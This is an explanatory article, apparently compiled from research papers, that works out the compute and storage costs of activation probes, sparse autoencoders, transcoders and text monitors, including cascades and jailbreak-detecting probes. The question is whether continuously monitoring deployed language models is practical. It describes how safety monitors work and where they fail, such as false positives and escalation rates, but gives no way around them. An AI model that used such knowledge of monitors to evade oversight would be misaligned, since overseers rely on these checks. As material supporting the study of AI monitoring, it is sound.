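# The compute cost of analysing model activations, and whether continuous activation monitoring is practical in deployment

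## Activations, monitors and how their cost is counted

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, that users never see. Researchers analyse activations to find out how a model arrived at an answer. In activation monitoring, developers run small classifiers on them while the model serves the public, for instance to catch people who want help with a weapon. Much of the appeal is that this takes less extra computation than having a second language model check the text, because the first model has to compute its activations anyway.

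The compute needed to analyse activations depends on whether the task is training a tool that decomposes them, explaining a single answer, or checking every token that a public service handles. A figure for one of these tasks is a poor guide to the others.

### One token's path through a model

When a parent types "My six-year-old has a fever, can she take aspirin?", the software splits the question into tokens and replaces each token with a list of numbers called a vector. The vector for "aspirin", assuming the word is a single token, passes through the model's layers in order, and each layer changes it in two steps. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, so the vector can reflect the child's age. A feed-forward step then transforms the vector without using the other tokens. Each step adds its result to the vector, and researchers call the running total the residual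 stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

An activation here is the vector for one token at one layer, though many authors also use the term for other values computed within a layer. The width, d, is how many numbers the vector holds. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) uses Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), 80 layers and a width of 8,192. Each token therefore produces 80 activations, or about 655,000 numbers.

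Serving software discards nearly all activations. Once layer 32 has its input, ordinary serving no longer needs the output of layer 31, and its memory is reused for the next calculation. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) calls activations "ephemeral tensors" and describes a 13-billion-parameter model on a chip with 40 gigabytes of memory. The parameters take about 65% of that memory, the key-value cache takes close to 30%, and activations share the small remainder with other data. The key-value cache holds two further vectors for each token at each layer, which the attention step uses whenever the model adds a token. As *GraniKV* (2026) explains, the software has to keep these vectors for every past token until the answer is complete. Without them, the model would have to process the whole conversation again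 for each new token.

Keeping activations in a server's scarcest memory, alongside the key-value cache, would leave room for fewer users. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, puts one layer's activations for about 8,000 tokens of the model LLaMA 2-13B at 80 megabytes, and the key-value cache for the same text at 6.7 gigabytes. At that rate, the activations of all 40 layers would take up about 3.4 gigabytes per conversation, half the size of the cache. Ordinary storage is cheap enough that McKenzie and colleagues kept 414 gigabytes of datasets and activations in the cloud for less than $10 a month. A monitor on a live service can avoid storing activations by using each one as it appears. Analysing unsaved activations later requires replaying the text, which takes another forward pass (one run of the model over its input).

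### Probes, feature dictionaries and text monitors

A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each of the d numbers by a learned weight and sums the results into a score. The probes of McKenzie and colleagues detect "high-stakes" conversations, in which an answer could do real harm. Their everyday example is a chatbot giving advice on medicine or investments, and the aspirin question would presumably count. To build one, researchers collect sample conversations, label each as high-stakes or low-stakes, record the activations at one layer (here layer 31), and adjust the weights until the scores separate the two groups. Since a conversation has many tokens, the probe also needs a rule for combining their scores, such as taking the mean, the maximum or the last token's score. An attention probe learns a second set of weights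 that determines how much each token counts.

One probe flagged a harmless message about fetching a food delivery through the emergency exit, but stopped flagging it when researchers deleted the word "emergency". This mistake is a false positive, and a monitor's false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags.

A probe detects only what its builders chose to label, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without labels. An SAE is a network that represents an activation as a few active features out of many thousands, then rebuilds the activation from them. Researchers hope that each feature will match something a person can recognise, such as drug dosages or small children, and they often call the full set a feature dictionary. A transcoder is similar, but it uses a few active features to predict a layer's output from its input, so that researchers can trace causes from one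 layer to the next.

Attribution means estimating how much each internal component contributed to a given output. If the model tells the parent not to give aspirin, attribution might show whether the child's age or the fever influenced that advice more. SAE features can also serve as a monitor's inputs, but McKenzie and colleagues left them out of their comparison because earlier work had raised doubts about how reliable they are for monitoring.

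A text monitor is a separate language model that classifies the monitored model's inputs or outputs without using its activations. Developers either fine-tune a model for this task, by training it further on labelled examples, or give a general-purpose model written instructions. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, warns that a text monitor about as capable as the model it checks could double the cost of running the service.

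This explains the interest in cascades, in which a monitor that uses little compute checks everything and passes doubtful cases to one that uses more. The escalation rate is the share of traffic it passes on. In the version that McKenzie and colleagues tested, a probe scores every conversation, and those whose scores rank nearest the middle go to a text monitor. For these conversations, the system averages the two monitors' scores. The rest keep the probe's score, so the system doesn't correct the probe's confident mistakes. An operator could instead escalate everything the probe flags. A false alarm from the probe would then use some extra compute but wouldn't disturb the user, provided the second monitor recognised it as false.

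### Counting operations

Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Nearly all of a language model's computation is multiplying vectors by large tables of parameters. For each token, the model multiplies each parameter by one incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which takes two operations. A forward pass through a model with N parameters therefore takes about 2N FLOPs per token, or about 140 billion for Llama-3.3-70B.

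Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how changing each parameter would alter the model's error. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives the cost of this pass. For every multiplication in the forward pass, the backward pass needs two of the same size. One finds how the error depends on the parameters, and the other finds how it depends on the layer's input, which is needed to continue the calculation in the previous layer. This adds 4 × N FLOPs per token to the forward pass's 2 × N, so training on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 4.2 × 10²³ FLOPs for each trillion tokens of training text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used this estimate to study how performance grows with compute, and *Truncate or Not?* (2026) still calls two operations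 forward and four backward "the usual convention".

For mixture-of-experts models, N has to mean active parameters, which is how *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) defines it. These models send each token through only a few of many alternative feed-forward blocks. The idle blocks take up memory but add no operations.

Both formulas leave out one part of the attention step, which takes more compute as the text gets longer because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones. According to the textbook, in a model with a width of about 8,000, this part takes as much compute as everything else at around 64,000 tokens. McKenzie and colleagues left it out because none of their texts was longer than 4,000 tokens, a length at which, by their formula, it adds less than 4% for Llama-3.3-70B. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) counted the operations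 of three Llama 2 models component by component, at a length of 4,096 tokens, and got totals 12% to 20% above 6 × N × D. The formulas are accurate enough to show that one monitor needs a thousand times the compute of another, but not to show whether a monitor adds 3% or 5% to the compute of a service, especially one that handles long documents.

### Prefill and decode

Two jobs with the same number of operations can also take very different amounts of time on the same chip. A model first processes the whole prompt at once, which is called prefill. It then writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it, and this is called decode. Both phases have to fetch the model's parameters from memory. During prefill, one fetch serves hundreds or thousands of tokens, so the work is compute-bound, meaning that arithmetic limits its speed. During decode, one fetch serves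 only one token per conversation. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the arithmetic units then stand idle while the chip moves data, which makes decode memory-bound.

How To Scale Your Model calculates when one of Google's chips, the TPU v5e, is limited by arithmetic rather than by reading memory. The chip can perform 197 trillion operations a second and read 820 billion bytes a second, or about 240 operations for each byte. A parameter commonly takes two bytes and is used in two operations per token, so the chip has to process about 240 tokens each time it reads the parameters before arithmetic becomes the limit. Most prompts are well over that length. Decode reaches that number only if the server advances 240 conversations in one batch, and even then the attention step stays memory-bound because the chip must read each conversation's key-value cache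 separately.

The chapter gives theoretical minimum times for a model with 30 billion parameters on 16 such chips. Adding one token to each conversation takes at least 2.5 milliseconds for four conversations and about 21 milliseconds for 256, so 64 times as many tokens take only about eight times as long.

GPU measurements in *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) show the same division between prefill and decode. However, *SPAD* (2025) finds that large batches make decode more compute-bound, while very short or very long prompts make prefill less so. *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) reports that models that reason at length before answering spend most of their time in decode.

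A probe's own operations might add almost no time, because decode often leaves arithmetic capacity unused. But copying activations to another processor and holding back each token until the probe returns a result both take time that a FLOP count doesn't include. A text monitor that reads a finished conversation and returns a single score does nearly all its work as prefill. If it were as large as the monitored model, it would roughly double the operations but might well increase the total time by a smaller factor.

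### Building, explaining and monitoring

A developer builds an analysis tool once for each model, or once for each new version. This involves running the model over a body of text to collect activations, then training the probe, SAE or transcoder on them. The natural comparison is with the compute used to train the model, 6 × N × D, which is also spent once. Probes are among the tools that need the least compute. McKenzie and colleagues needed at most two hours on a single Nvidia A100 chip to train theirs from saved activations, and spent about $7,000 on compute for the whole project, including failed experiments and the text monitors they fine-tuned.

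Analysing an output on demand uses compute only when somebody requests the analysis. An investigator replays the conversation, recovers the activations and runs an attribution method on them. A sensible unit for measuring the compute this takes is one forward pass over the same text. If a method took as much compute as 100 forward passes, using it on one conversation in a million would add 0.01% to the service's compute, while using it on every conversation would multiply that compute by about 100.

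Monitoring every token is a running cost that rises with traffic, so it is compared with the serving bill, which is what the provider would pay to run the model without monitoring. The monitoring overhead is the extra compute or time as a share of what the model needs without monitoring. The serving bill also varies, because a provider can spread each forward pass over more chips to answer faster at a higher cost per token. The research organisation Epoch AI examines this trade-off in *Inference Economics of Language Models*. McKenzie and colleagues count only running cost when they compare probes with text monitors. They treat every monitor as already trained and add nothing for the activations, because the model already produces them when it answers.

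The formulas allow a rough comparison of one-off and running compute. Training takes 6 × N FLOPs per token and serving takes 2 × N, so a model that has served three times as many tokens as it trained on has used as much compute in service as in training. At that point, a tool that took 1% of training compute to build and a monitor that adds 1% to the compute of every forward pass have used the same amount. After that, the monitor has used more, and the difference grows as the model serves more tokens.

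## What operation counts predict

Developers can estimate a monitor's overhead from its size before building it. Probes, SAEs and text monitors, like the model itself, take about two operations per parameter for each token. The monitoring overhead in FLOPs, as a fraction of the model's own compute, is therefore roughly the monitor's parameter count divided by the model's. These estimates are calculated from published model dimensions, not measured on running systems.

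### The cost of each monitor per token

A linear probe on one layer has one weight for each of the activation's d numbers, so scoring a token takes about 2d FLOPs. A probe that uses all L layers joins their activation vectors end to end, so it has L × d weights and takes 2Ld FLOPs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes an all-layer probe that the AI company Anthropic trained to catch jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. The probe missed more jailbreaks when the researchers gave it fewer layers. It combines scores across tokens with a running average, which adds a few operations per token and requires the server to store only one number between tokens.

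Other ways of combining tokens change the cost by small factors. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) gives formulas for four single-layer probes. A probe that scores only the last token takes 2d FLOPs for the whole conversation. A probe that averages the activations before scoring them needs about d additions per token, because it computes the weighted sum only once. A rolling probe scores every token, averages the scores over windows of 16 tokens and keeps the highest average, which takes about 2d FLOPs per token. An attention probe computes two weighted sums for every token, so it takes about 4d FLOPs per token.

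SAEs need far more FLOPs than a single linear probe. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) presents a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. The first half of an SAE, the encoder, multiplies the activation by a table with one row of d weights per feature, then sets every feature below a threshold to zero. Each row amounts to a linear probe, so an encoder with m features takes 2dm FLOPs per token on each layer. A monitor can skip the second half, the decoder, because it doesn't need to rebuild the activation.

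An operator who wants only a few features can use much less compute. Each feature in Gemma Scope has its own threshold, so a monitor could calculate only a dozen features, using the same compute as a dozen single-layer probes. This doesn't work for TopK SAEs, another common design, because they keep a fixed number of the largest features, and the encoder has to calculate every feature to find those.

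Replay and text monitors both involve running a whole language model. Replaying text takes 2N FLOPs per token, like any forward pass, and a text monitor with P parameters takes 2P, provided it reads each token once. If it checked a 1,000-token answer after every 100 tokens and started from the beginning each time, it would read 5,500 tokens. Caching the monitor's keys and values avoids this rereading, and Cunningham and colleagues rely on such caching to check answers while the model is still writing them.

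### A worked example: Gemma 2 9B

Google has published the dimensions of Gemma 2 9B and SAEs for all its layers. According to the technical report, *Gemma 2* (2024), the model has 42 layers, a width of 3,584 and 9.24 billion parameters. A forward pass takes 2 × 9.24 billion, or about 18.5 billion, FLOPs per token. A linear probe on one layer takes 2 × 3,584, or 7,168, FLOPs per token. The other rows are calculated with the same formulas.

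| Monitor | Formula | FLOPs per token | Share of a forward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, one layer | 2d | 7,168 | 0.00004% |
| Linear probe, all 42 layers | 2Ld | 301,056 | 0.002% |
| SAE with 16,384 features, one layer | 2dm | 117 million | 0.6% |
| SAE with 131,072 features, one layer | 2dm | 940 million | 5% |
| SAEs with 16,384 features, all 42 layers | 2Ldm | 4.9 billion | 27% |
| SAE with 1,048,576 features, one layer | 2dm | 7.5 billion | 41% |
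| Text monitor with 4 billion parameters | 2P | 8 billion | 43% |
| Replay | 2N | 18.5 billion | 100% |

Probes take so little compute that it hardly matters how many layers they read. An operator could run about 600 all-layer probes, each trained to detect a different kind of misuse, before they added 1% to the compute of the forward pass.

Whether the overhead of SAEs is tolerable depends on the choice of layers and features. Running the 131,072-feature SAEs on the residual stream at all 42 layers would take about 39.5 billion FLOPs per token, more than twice the compute of the model itself. Gemma Scope also includes SAEs for the outputs of the attention and feed-forward steps. Running the 16,384-feature versions at all three places in every layer would add about 84% to the model's compute.

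These shares are slightly too low for prompts. About 0.9 billion of Gemma 2 9B's parameters form a table that converts tokens into vectors. The model uses the same table at the end to score all 256,128 possible next tokens, but while reading a prompt, it has to compute those scores only after the last token. Without them, a forward pass takes about 16.6 billion FLOPs per token, which raises the share for the 16,384-feature SAEs on all layers from 27% to 30%.

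The same monitor adds a smaller percentage of compute to a larger model. Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* lists the newer Gemma 4 31B as having 60 layers, a width of 5,376 and 30.7 billion parameters. An all-layer probe would add 0.001% to the model's compute, and 16,384-feature SAEs on every layer would add 17%. However, a wider activation may need more features to describe it. If the number of features grew in proportion to the width, the SAEs would add about 26%, nearly the same as for Gemma 2 9B. For Llama-3.3-70B, the 16,384-feature SAEs would add about 15%.

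Counting only active parameters makes a large difference for mixture-of-experts models. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. A text monitor with 4 billion parameters is only 0.6% of DeepSeek-R1's total parameter count, but it would add about 11% to the compute of each forward pass.

### Checking Anthropic's count

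Cunningham and colleagues use a similar calculation to show how little compute a probe needs. By their figures, Gemma 3 27B has 46 layers and a width of 4,096, so a probe on all layers takes 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, FLOPs per token. They compare this with a forward pass through Gemma 3 4B, their stand-in for a small text monitor, which takes about 8 billion FLOPs per token. On these figures, the text monitor needs about 21,000 times as many operations as the probe.

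*Gemma explained* (Ji, 2025), a post on Google's developer blog, lists different dimensions for Gemma 3 27B: 62 layers and a width of 5,376. A configuration file posted by a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face contains the same two numbers. The corrected count is 2 × 62 × 5,376, or 666,624 FLOPs per token, 77% more than the paper's figure. The wrong dimensions may come from the previous generation, Gemma 2 27B, which has 46 layers. Its width is 4,608, but its attention step works with 32 blocks of 128 numbers, or 4,096 in total.

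The figure for the text monitor is about right. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* gives Gemma 3 4B about 3.9 billion parameters, excluding the part that processes images, so a forward pass takes 7.8 billion FLOPs per token. That is about 12,000 times the corrected figure for the probe. The mistake makes no practical difference to the argument, because the probe adds about 0.001% to the compute for a forward pass through Gemma 3 27B, while the text monitor adds about 14%.

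Guan and colleagues report a much larger ratio, about 760,000, mainly because their probe uses one layer instead of all of them. It runs on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba. For an average conversation of 442 tokens, their rolling probe takes 4.53 million FLOPs. Qwen3Guard, a text monitor with 4 billion parameters, splits the same text into slightly fewer tokens and takes 3.42 trillion FLOPs.

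Such ratios are a poor guide to how much compute an operator would save. Qwen2.5-32B needs about 28 trillion FLOPs to process the same 442 tokens. Qwen3Guard adds about 12% to that and the probe adds almost nothing, so switching from Qwen3Guard to the probe saves about that 12%. A probe that needed 100 times as many operations would save practically the same amount.

### When the activations are not available

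All these calculations leave out the compute needed to produce the activations, as McKenzie and colleagues do. Guan and colleagues point out that probes lose their compute advantage when a finished conversation has to be run through a model just to obtain activations. In some of their experiments, they ran conversations produced by a model with 1.5 billion parameters through Qwen2.5-32B to obtain activations for their probe. By the 2N formula, this takes about 21 times as much compute per token as the small model's forward pass, and eight times as much as Qwen3Guard would have needed.

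A replay can stop at the layer the probe uses. Running only the first 20 layers of Gemma 2 9B takes about 43% of the compute of a full forward pass. An operator can also replay only a sample of traffic. Replaying 1% adds about 1% to the compute but gives no protection for the other 99%.

Researchers who expect to analyse a text more than once can store its activations instead of recomputing them. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than generating them once more. But they were reusing the same few billion tokens to train many SAEs. A public service would have to store activations for all its traffic to have them for the few conversations someone later wanted to examine.

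### Adding a second monitor

The overhead of a cascade is the compute used by the first monitor plus the escalation rate multiplied by the compute used by the second. Cunningham and colleagues first tried a cascade of two text monitors. The first monitor was about a third the size of the second and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. If running the second monitor on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, this cascade takes 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43 units. The first monitor accounts for 77% of that, which matches the share in the paper.

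Replacing the first monitor with a probe removes nearly all of the 0.33. If the probe escalates 5.5% of traffic, as it did in Anthropic's later trial on production traffic, the cascade uses about 0.055, or about an eighth of 0.43. This matches the roughly eightfold reduction the paper reports.

Strictly, the escalation rate in this formula should be a share of tokens rather than of conversations. A long conversation gives the probe more chances to flag it, and the second monitor then has to process all of it. If a probe flagged 5% of conversations and these were three times as long as the average, the second monitor would process 15% of all tokens.

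### Recurring overhead and training compute

A monitor that adds 1% catches up with a one-off cost of 1% of training compute once the model has served three times its training tokens. To work this out for other percentages, suppose that a monitor adds a share r to every forward pass. After the model has served S tokens, the monitor has used r × 2N × S FLOPs. Setting this equal to a share f of the compute needed to train on D tokens gives:

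r × 2N × S = f × 6N × D

S / D = 3f / r

The number of parameters cancels out, so the result doesn't depend on model size. For a monitor with an overhead of 1% and a one-off project that uses 15% of training compute, S / D is 3 × 0.15 / 0.01, or 45. The monitor will have used as much compute as the project once the model has served 45 times as many tokens as it trained on.

Google trained Gemma 2 9B on 8 trillion tokens, so its break-even point is 360 trillion tokens. A service that processed a trillion tokens a day, counting prompts and answers, would take almost a year to reach it. Using 15% of a model's training compute up front is realistic for a large project. Lieberum and colleagues built Gemma Scope with over 20% as much compute as it took to train GPT-3, which by the usual formula is roughly 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B.

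The break-even point, where running a monitor has used as much compute as a one-off computation, varies greatly with the type of monitor. The last two columns give this point in tokens served, as a multiple of training tokens, for one-off computations that use 1% or 15% of training compute.

| Monitor on Gemma 2 9B | Overhead | Equals 1% of training compute | Equals 15% of training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
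| Linear probe, all layers | 0.0016% | 1,800 times | 28,000 times |
| SAE with 16,384 features, one layer | 0.64% | 4.7 times | 71 times |
| Any monitor that adds 1% | 1% | 3 times | 45 times |
| SAE with 131,072 features, one layer | 5.1% | 0.6 times | 9 times |
| SAEs with 16,384 features, all layers | 27% | 0.1 times | 1.7 times |
| Text monitor with 4 billion parameters | 43% | 0.07 times | 1 time |

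Running a probe is unlikely ever to use 15% as much compute as training the model, because the model would have to serve more than 200,000 trillion tokens first. Running SAEs on every layer would reach 15% before the model had served twice as many tokens as it was trained on. A developer with enough compute to build a large set of SAEs might therefore still find that running them on all traffic takes too much. Using them only for occasional investigations avoids that problem.

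Training a model on more tokens raises the break-even point in absolute terms. Google trained Gemma 3 27B on 14 trillion tokens, so a break-even point of 45 times that number would be 630 trillion tokens.

Training compute can also exceed 6 × N × D. Google trained Gemma 2 9B by distillation, in which a small model learns from the probabilities a larger one assigns to possible next tokens. *Gemma 2* indicates that the larger model was Gemma 2 27B. Running that model once over every training token would take about 54 billion FLOPs per token, almost as much as the 55 billion needed to train the smaller one. Counting the compute for both models would raise the break-even point for a 1% overhead from 45 to about 89 times the training tokens.

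### What the counts leave out

An SAE needs memory as well as arithmetic. At two bytes per number, the 16,384-feature encoder for one layer of Gemma 2 9B occupies 117 megabytes. Encoders for all 42 layers occupy 4.9 gigabytes, compared with 18.5 gigabytes for the model, leaving less memory for users' key-value caches. During decode, the chip would also have to read all the encoders each time it generates the next token for a batch of conversations. Lieberum and colleagues used four bytes per number in their experiments, which would double the encoders' size. The weights of an all-layer probe occupy only 0.3 megabytes.

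When Lieberum and colleagues trained small SAEs, copying activations to the chips could take longer than the training step itself. Even after careful tuning, training a 131,072-feature SAE used only about 51% of the chips' theoretical arithmetic capacity, so each step took about twice as long as one would predict from its operation count.

A probe that runs on the same chip as the model avoids most of the copying, but engineers have to build it into the serving software and keep it working as that software changes. A FLOP count doesn't include their time or any time spent waiting for the probe's score.

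An accurate probe and a useless one also have the same operation count, although a probe's mistakes can use far more compute than the probe does. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their text monitors did. In a cascade where a probe on Gemma 2 9B escalates to a 4-billion-parameter text monitor, each additional 1% of tokens escalated by mistake adds 0.43% to the compute, more than 250 times what the all-layer probe adds. An operator who blocked answers on the probe's score alone would avoid this extra compute, but might then refuse a student's ordinary chemistry question.

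## What developers spent on building feature dictionaries

Google DeepMind used nearly all the compute for Gemma Scope to train more than 2,000 SAEs, which cover every layer of two models several times over. A monitor might need only one SAE on one layer, which can take less than a ten-thousandth of the model's training compute to build.

### Making a suite

Lieberum and colleagues gave the first full public account of such a project when they released Gemma Scope in 2024. They ran text through each model and recorded activations from the attention output, feed-forward output and residual stream in every layer. They shuffled the activations in groups of about a million, mixing tokens from different documents, and stored them on hard drives.

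An SAE then trains on batches of 4,096 activations, adjusting its weights to reduce a combined error:

(squared difference between original and rebuilt activation) + λ × (number of active features)

The number λ sets how heavily training penalises the SAE for active features. A high λ produces short descriptions that are easier to read but leave out more of the activation. Researchers don't know in advance which balance will suit a later investigation, so Lieberum and colleagues trained several versions of each SAE with different values of λ. They also varied the number of features, from 16,384 to about a million.

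To evaluate an SAE, the researchers replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions during a forward pass and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. They used 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens. Evaluating 2,000 SAEs this way on Gemma 2 9B would take about 0.1% of the compute that went into the suite. But a good score doesn't guarantee useful features, and the researchers note that their field has no agreed measure of an SAE's quality, so it is hard to tell whether a much smaller project would have been good enough.

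The finished suite has SAEs for more than 400 combinations of model, layer, place and number of features. Counting those with different values of λ, it has over 2,000 SAEs. Each was trained on 4 billion to 16 billion tokens.

### Where the compute went

In the announcement on Google DeepMind's website, Lieberum and colleagues put the total at about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. This agrees with the paper's figure of over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so by the usual formula its training took 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³ FLOPs. Training Gemma 2 9B took about 4.4 × 10²³ FLOPs, and 15% of that is about 6.7 × 10²², or 21% of GPT-3's total. The 15% figure leaves out the compute of the larger model used in distillation, and including it would lower the suite's share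 to about 7.5%.

Training an SAE with m features on activations of dimension d takes about 12dm FLOPs per token, or six for each weight in its encoder and decoder. For an SAE with 131,072 features on the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B, this is 5.6 billion FLOPs per token, less than a third of a forward pass through the model. But training one such SAE at three places in each of the model's 42 layers takes about 40 times as much compute per token as the forward pass.

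The table applies the formula to one version of everything in the suite. It accounts for the slightly wider inputs (4,096 numbers) of the attention SAEs in Gemma 2 9B.

| Part of Gemma Scope | Number | Tokens for each | FLOPs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 features, every place in Gemma 2 9B | 126 | 8 billion | 6.0 × 10²¹ | 50% |
| 1,048,576 features, three layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 6 | 16 billion | 3.6 × 10²¹ | 30% |
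| 65,536 features, every place in Gemma 2 2B | 78 | 8 billion | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 9% |
| 16,384 features, every place in both models | 204 | 4 billion | 0.5 × 10²¹ | 4% |
| Everything else, including one set of transcoders | 43 | 4 or 8 billion | 0.9 × 10²¹ | 7% |

This adds up to about 1.2 × 10²² FLOPs. With nearly five versions of each SAE, the total is between 5.5 and 6 × 10²², close to the 6.3 to 6.7 × 10²² calculated from Google's figures. The difference could come from runs that Google didn't release, or from extra versions of the largest SAEs.

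Producing the activations took very little compute by comparison. Running 8 billion tokens through Gemma 2 9B takes 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, about 0.2% of the total. Lieberum and colleagues also needed activations from Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 27B and a chat version of the 9B model. Even assuming a generous 16 billion tokens for each of the two main models, all the forward passes together come to about 1.5% of the total.

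Processing less text would therefore save almost no compute unless the SAEs also trained on less of it. Leaving out the million-feature SAEs, which cover only six places, would save 30%.

Google's software processed a training batch for a 131,072-feature SAE in 45 milliseconds on eight TPUv3 chips, an older generation of Google's hardware. Eight billion tokens make almost 2 million batches, so one SAE takes about a day to train. Training five versions at each of the 126 places would take the same eight chips about 21 months.

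### Storing the activations

A token of text takes up a few bytes, but its activations at all 126 places in Gemma 2 9B take up about 1.9 megabytes at four bytes per number. Lieberum and colleagues put the activations for 8 billion tokens at about 100 tebibytes for a single place, and about 17 pebibytes for all places in the two main models combined. In total they stored about 20 pebibytes, or roughly 22 petabytes.

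Lieberum and colleagues stored so many activations because they reused them for many SAEs. Running the text through the model again for each of about 630 SAEs with 131,072 features would have taken up to 9 × 10²² FLOPs, more than the entire project took. Stopping each pass at the layer the SAE was trained on would have roughly halved that. A team could avoid both the storage and the repeated passes by training all the SAEs at once and discarding the activations after use, but it would have to choose every setting beforehand. Lieberum and colleagues wanted to be able to change λ or retrain an SAE at will.

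Storage is also a bottleneck, because training an SAE on Gemma 2 9B at full speed requires reading more than a gibibyte per second from disk. The team built servers that read each batch once and passed it to several training jobs. If a job fell behind, the servers could read the data again.

Smaller teams can compress the activations they store. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents open software for training transcoders and reports cutting one set of activations from about 20 terabytes to about 4 by storing each number in one byte and then applying ordinary file compression. These figures are only approximate, because the largest reduction reported for this method is a factor of 3.6, which would leave about 5.6 terabytes. The one-byte format also introduces a reconstruction error of 12.5%. In the paper's tests, reading stored activations was faster than recomputing them,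 but writing them to disk took long enough that storing them saved time only after several reuses.

### Gemma Scope 2

Google's second suite covers five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with both SAEs and transcoders for every layer. According to the announcement, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over 1 trillion parameters. It used about five times as much storage as the first suite.

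*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) doesn't give the total compute used, or the number of training tokens needed to calculate it. If each tool was trained on 8 billion tokens, as most in the first Gemma Scope suite were, training a trillion parameters would take about 4.8 × 10²² FLOPs, or about 2% of the training compute of Gemma 3 27B. The real total could be several times higher, because the SAEs that the paper lists for every layer of the 27B model have about a trillion parameters by themselves.

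McDougall and colleagues saved some compute on the chat versions of the models by taking the SAEs for each base model, which has learned only to continue text, and training them further on conversations. Lieberum and colleagues had already found that SAEs from the base version of Gemma 2 9B worked almost as well on the chat version as SAEs trained specifically for it, as measured by the effect on the model's predictions, though they reconstructed the activations somewhat less accurately. A developer who fine-tunes a model may therefore be able to keep using its existing SAEs, or update them with much less compute than the original training took.

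### Tools that span several layers

A concept often persists through many layers of a model, and separate transcoders learn it again at each one. Anthropic introduced the cross-layer transcoder, which avoids this repetition. Each of its features reads the activation at one layer and helps predict the feed-forward output of that layer and all later ones. This simplifies tracing the causes of an output, but it makes the transcoder much larger.

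Each feature has a separate set of d decoder weights for each layer it writes to. In a model with L layers, a feature in the first layer has L sets and a feature in the last layer has one, so there are L × (L + 1) / 2 layer pairs. A 16-layer model has 136 pairs and a 62-layer model has 1,953. With the same number of features per layer, about four times as many layers means about 14 times as many decoder weights.

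Draye and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B, a 16-layer model from Meta with a width of 2,048. The transcoder has 65,536 features per layer and about 20 billion parameters, roughly 16 times as many as the model it analyses.

Most of the decoder's arithmetic is unnecessary, because only a few features are active for any one token and the rest contribute nothing to the result. An ordinary matrix multiplication processes the weights of every feature, whereas a sparse kernel, a small program for the chip, fetches and adds up only the weights of the active ones. McDougall and colleagues report that this makes the number of operations grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers rather than its square. The kernel doesn't reduce the number of parameters, so they still had to split the decoder across many chips.

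Sparse kernels are easiest to use when the number of active features is fixed in advance, as in TopK designs, because the software can then plan its memory use. The paper is unclear about how much the released tools benefited from these kernels. Its introduction presents them as a solution to the cost of multi-layer training. An appendix says that the final release contains only threshold-based SAEs, and that extending the kernels to that design brought no benefit at Google's scale. But it also describes training multi-layer tools with a TopK method and converting them to thresholds afterwards.

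Draye and colleagues' software starts training with ordinary multiplication and switches to a sparse method, which fetches individual weights, once few enough features are active for that to be faster. For a transcoder with 32 times as many features per layer as the model's width, the break-even point is about 100 active features. Their transcoder had fewer than that from about a third of the way through training.

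Even with these savings, McDougall and colleagues built cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models. They also trained crosscoders, a type of SAE that describes several layers with one set of features, for every model size, but limited them to four layers. To shorten training, they started both kinds of tool from the weights of single-layer tools that were already trained.

### Hours on a chip

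The run on Llama 3.2 1B used 300 million tokens and took 17 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips, or 136 chip-hours. Renting the chips at $3 an hour each would cost about $400. By the formula, training 20 billion parameters on 300 million tokens takes 3.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second, and at half that speed one chip would need 21 hours. The actual run used more than six times as many chip-hours, although sparse decoding should have reduced the number of operations. Loading activations and passing results between chips may explain part of the difference.

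The same calculation gives a rough estimate of the compute needed for larger models. Training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B on a billion tokens would take about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, or a little over 200 H100-hours at half the GPU's peak speed. Training one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B on 3 billion tokens would take about 7 × 10²¹ FLOPs, or about 4,000 H100-hours. These are 1.3% and 1.6% of the compute used to train the two models, based on the training data sizes in *Gemma 2*. If the software were as slow as in the Llama run, the larger transcoder would take about 27,000 H100-hours.

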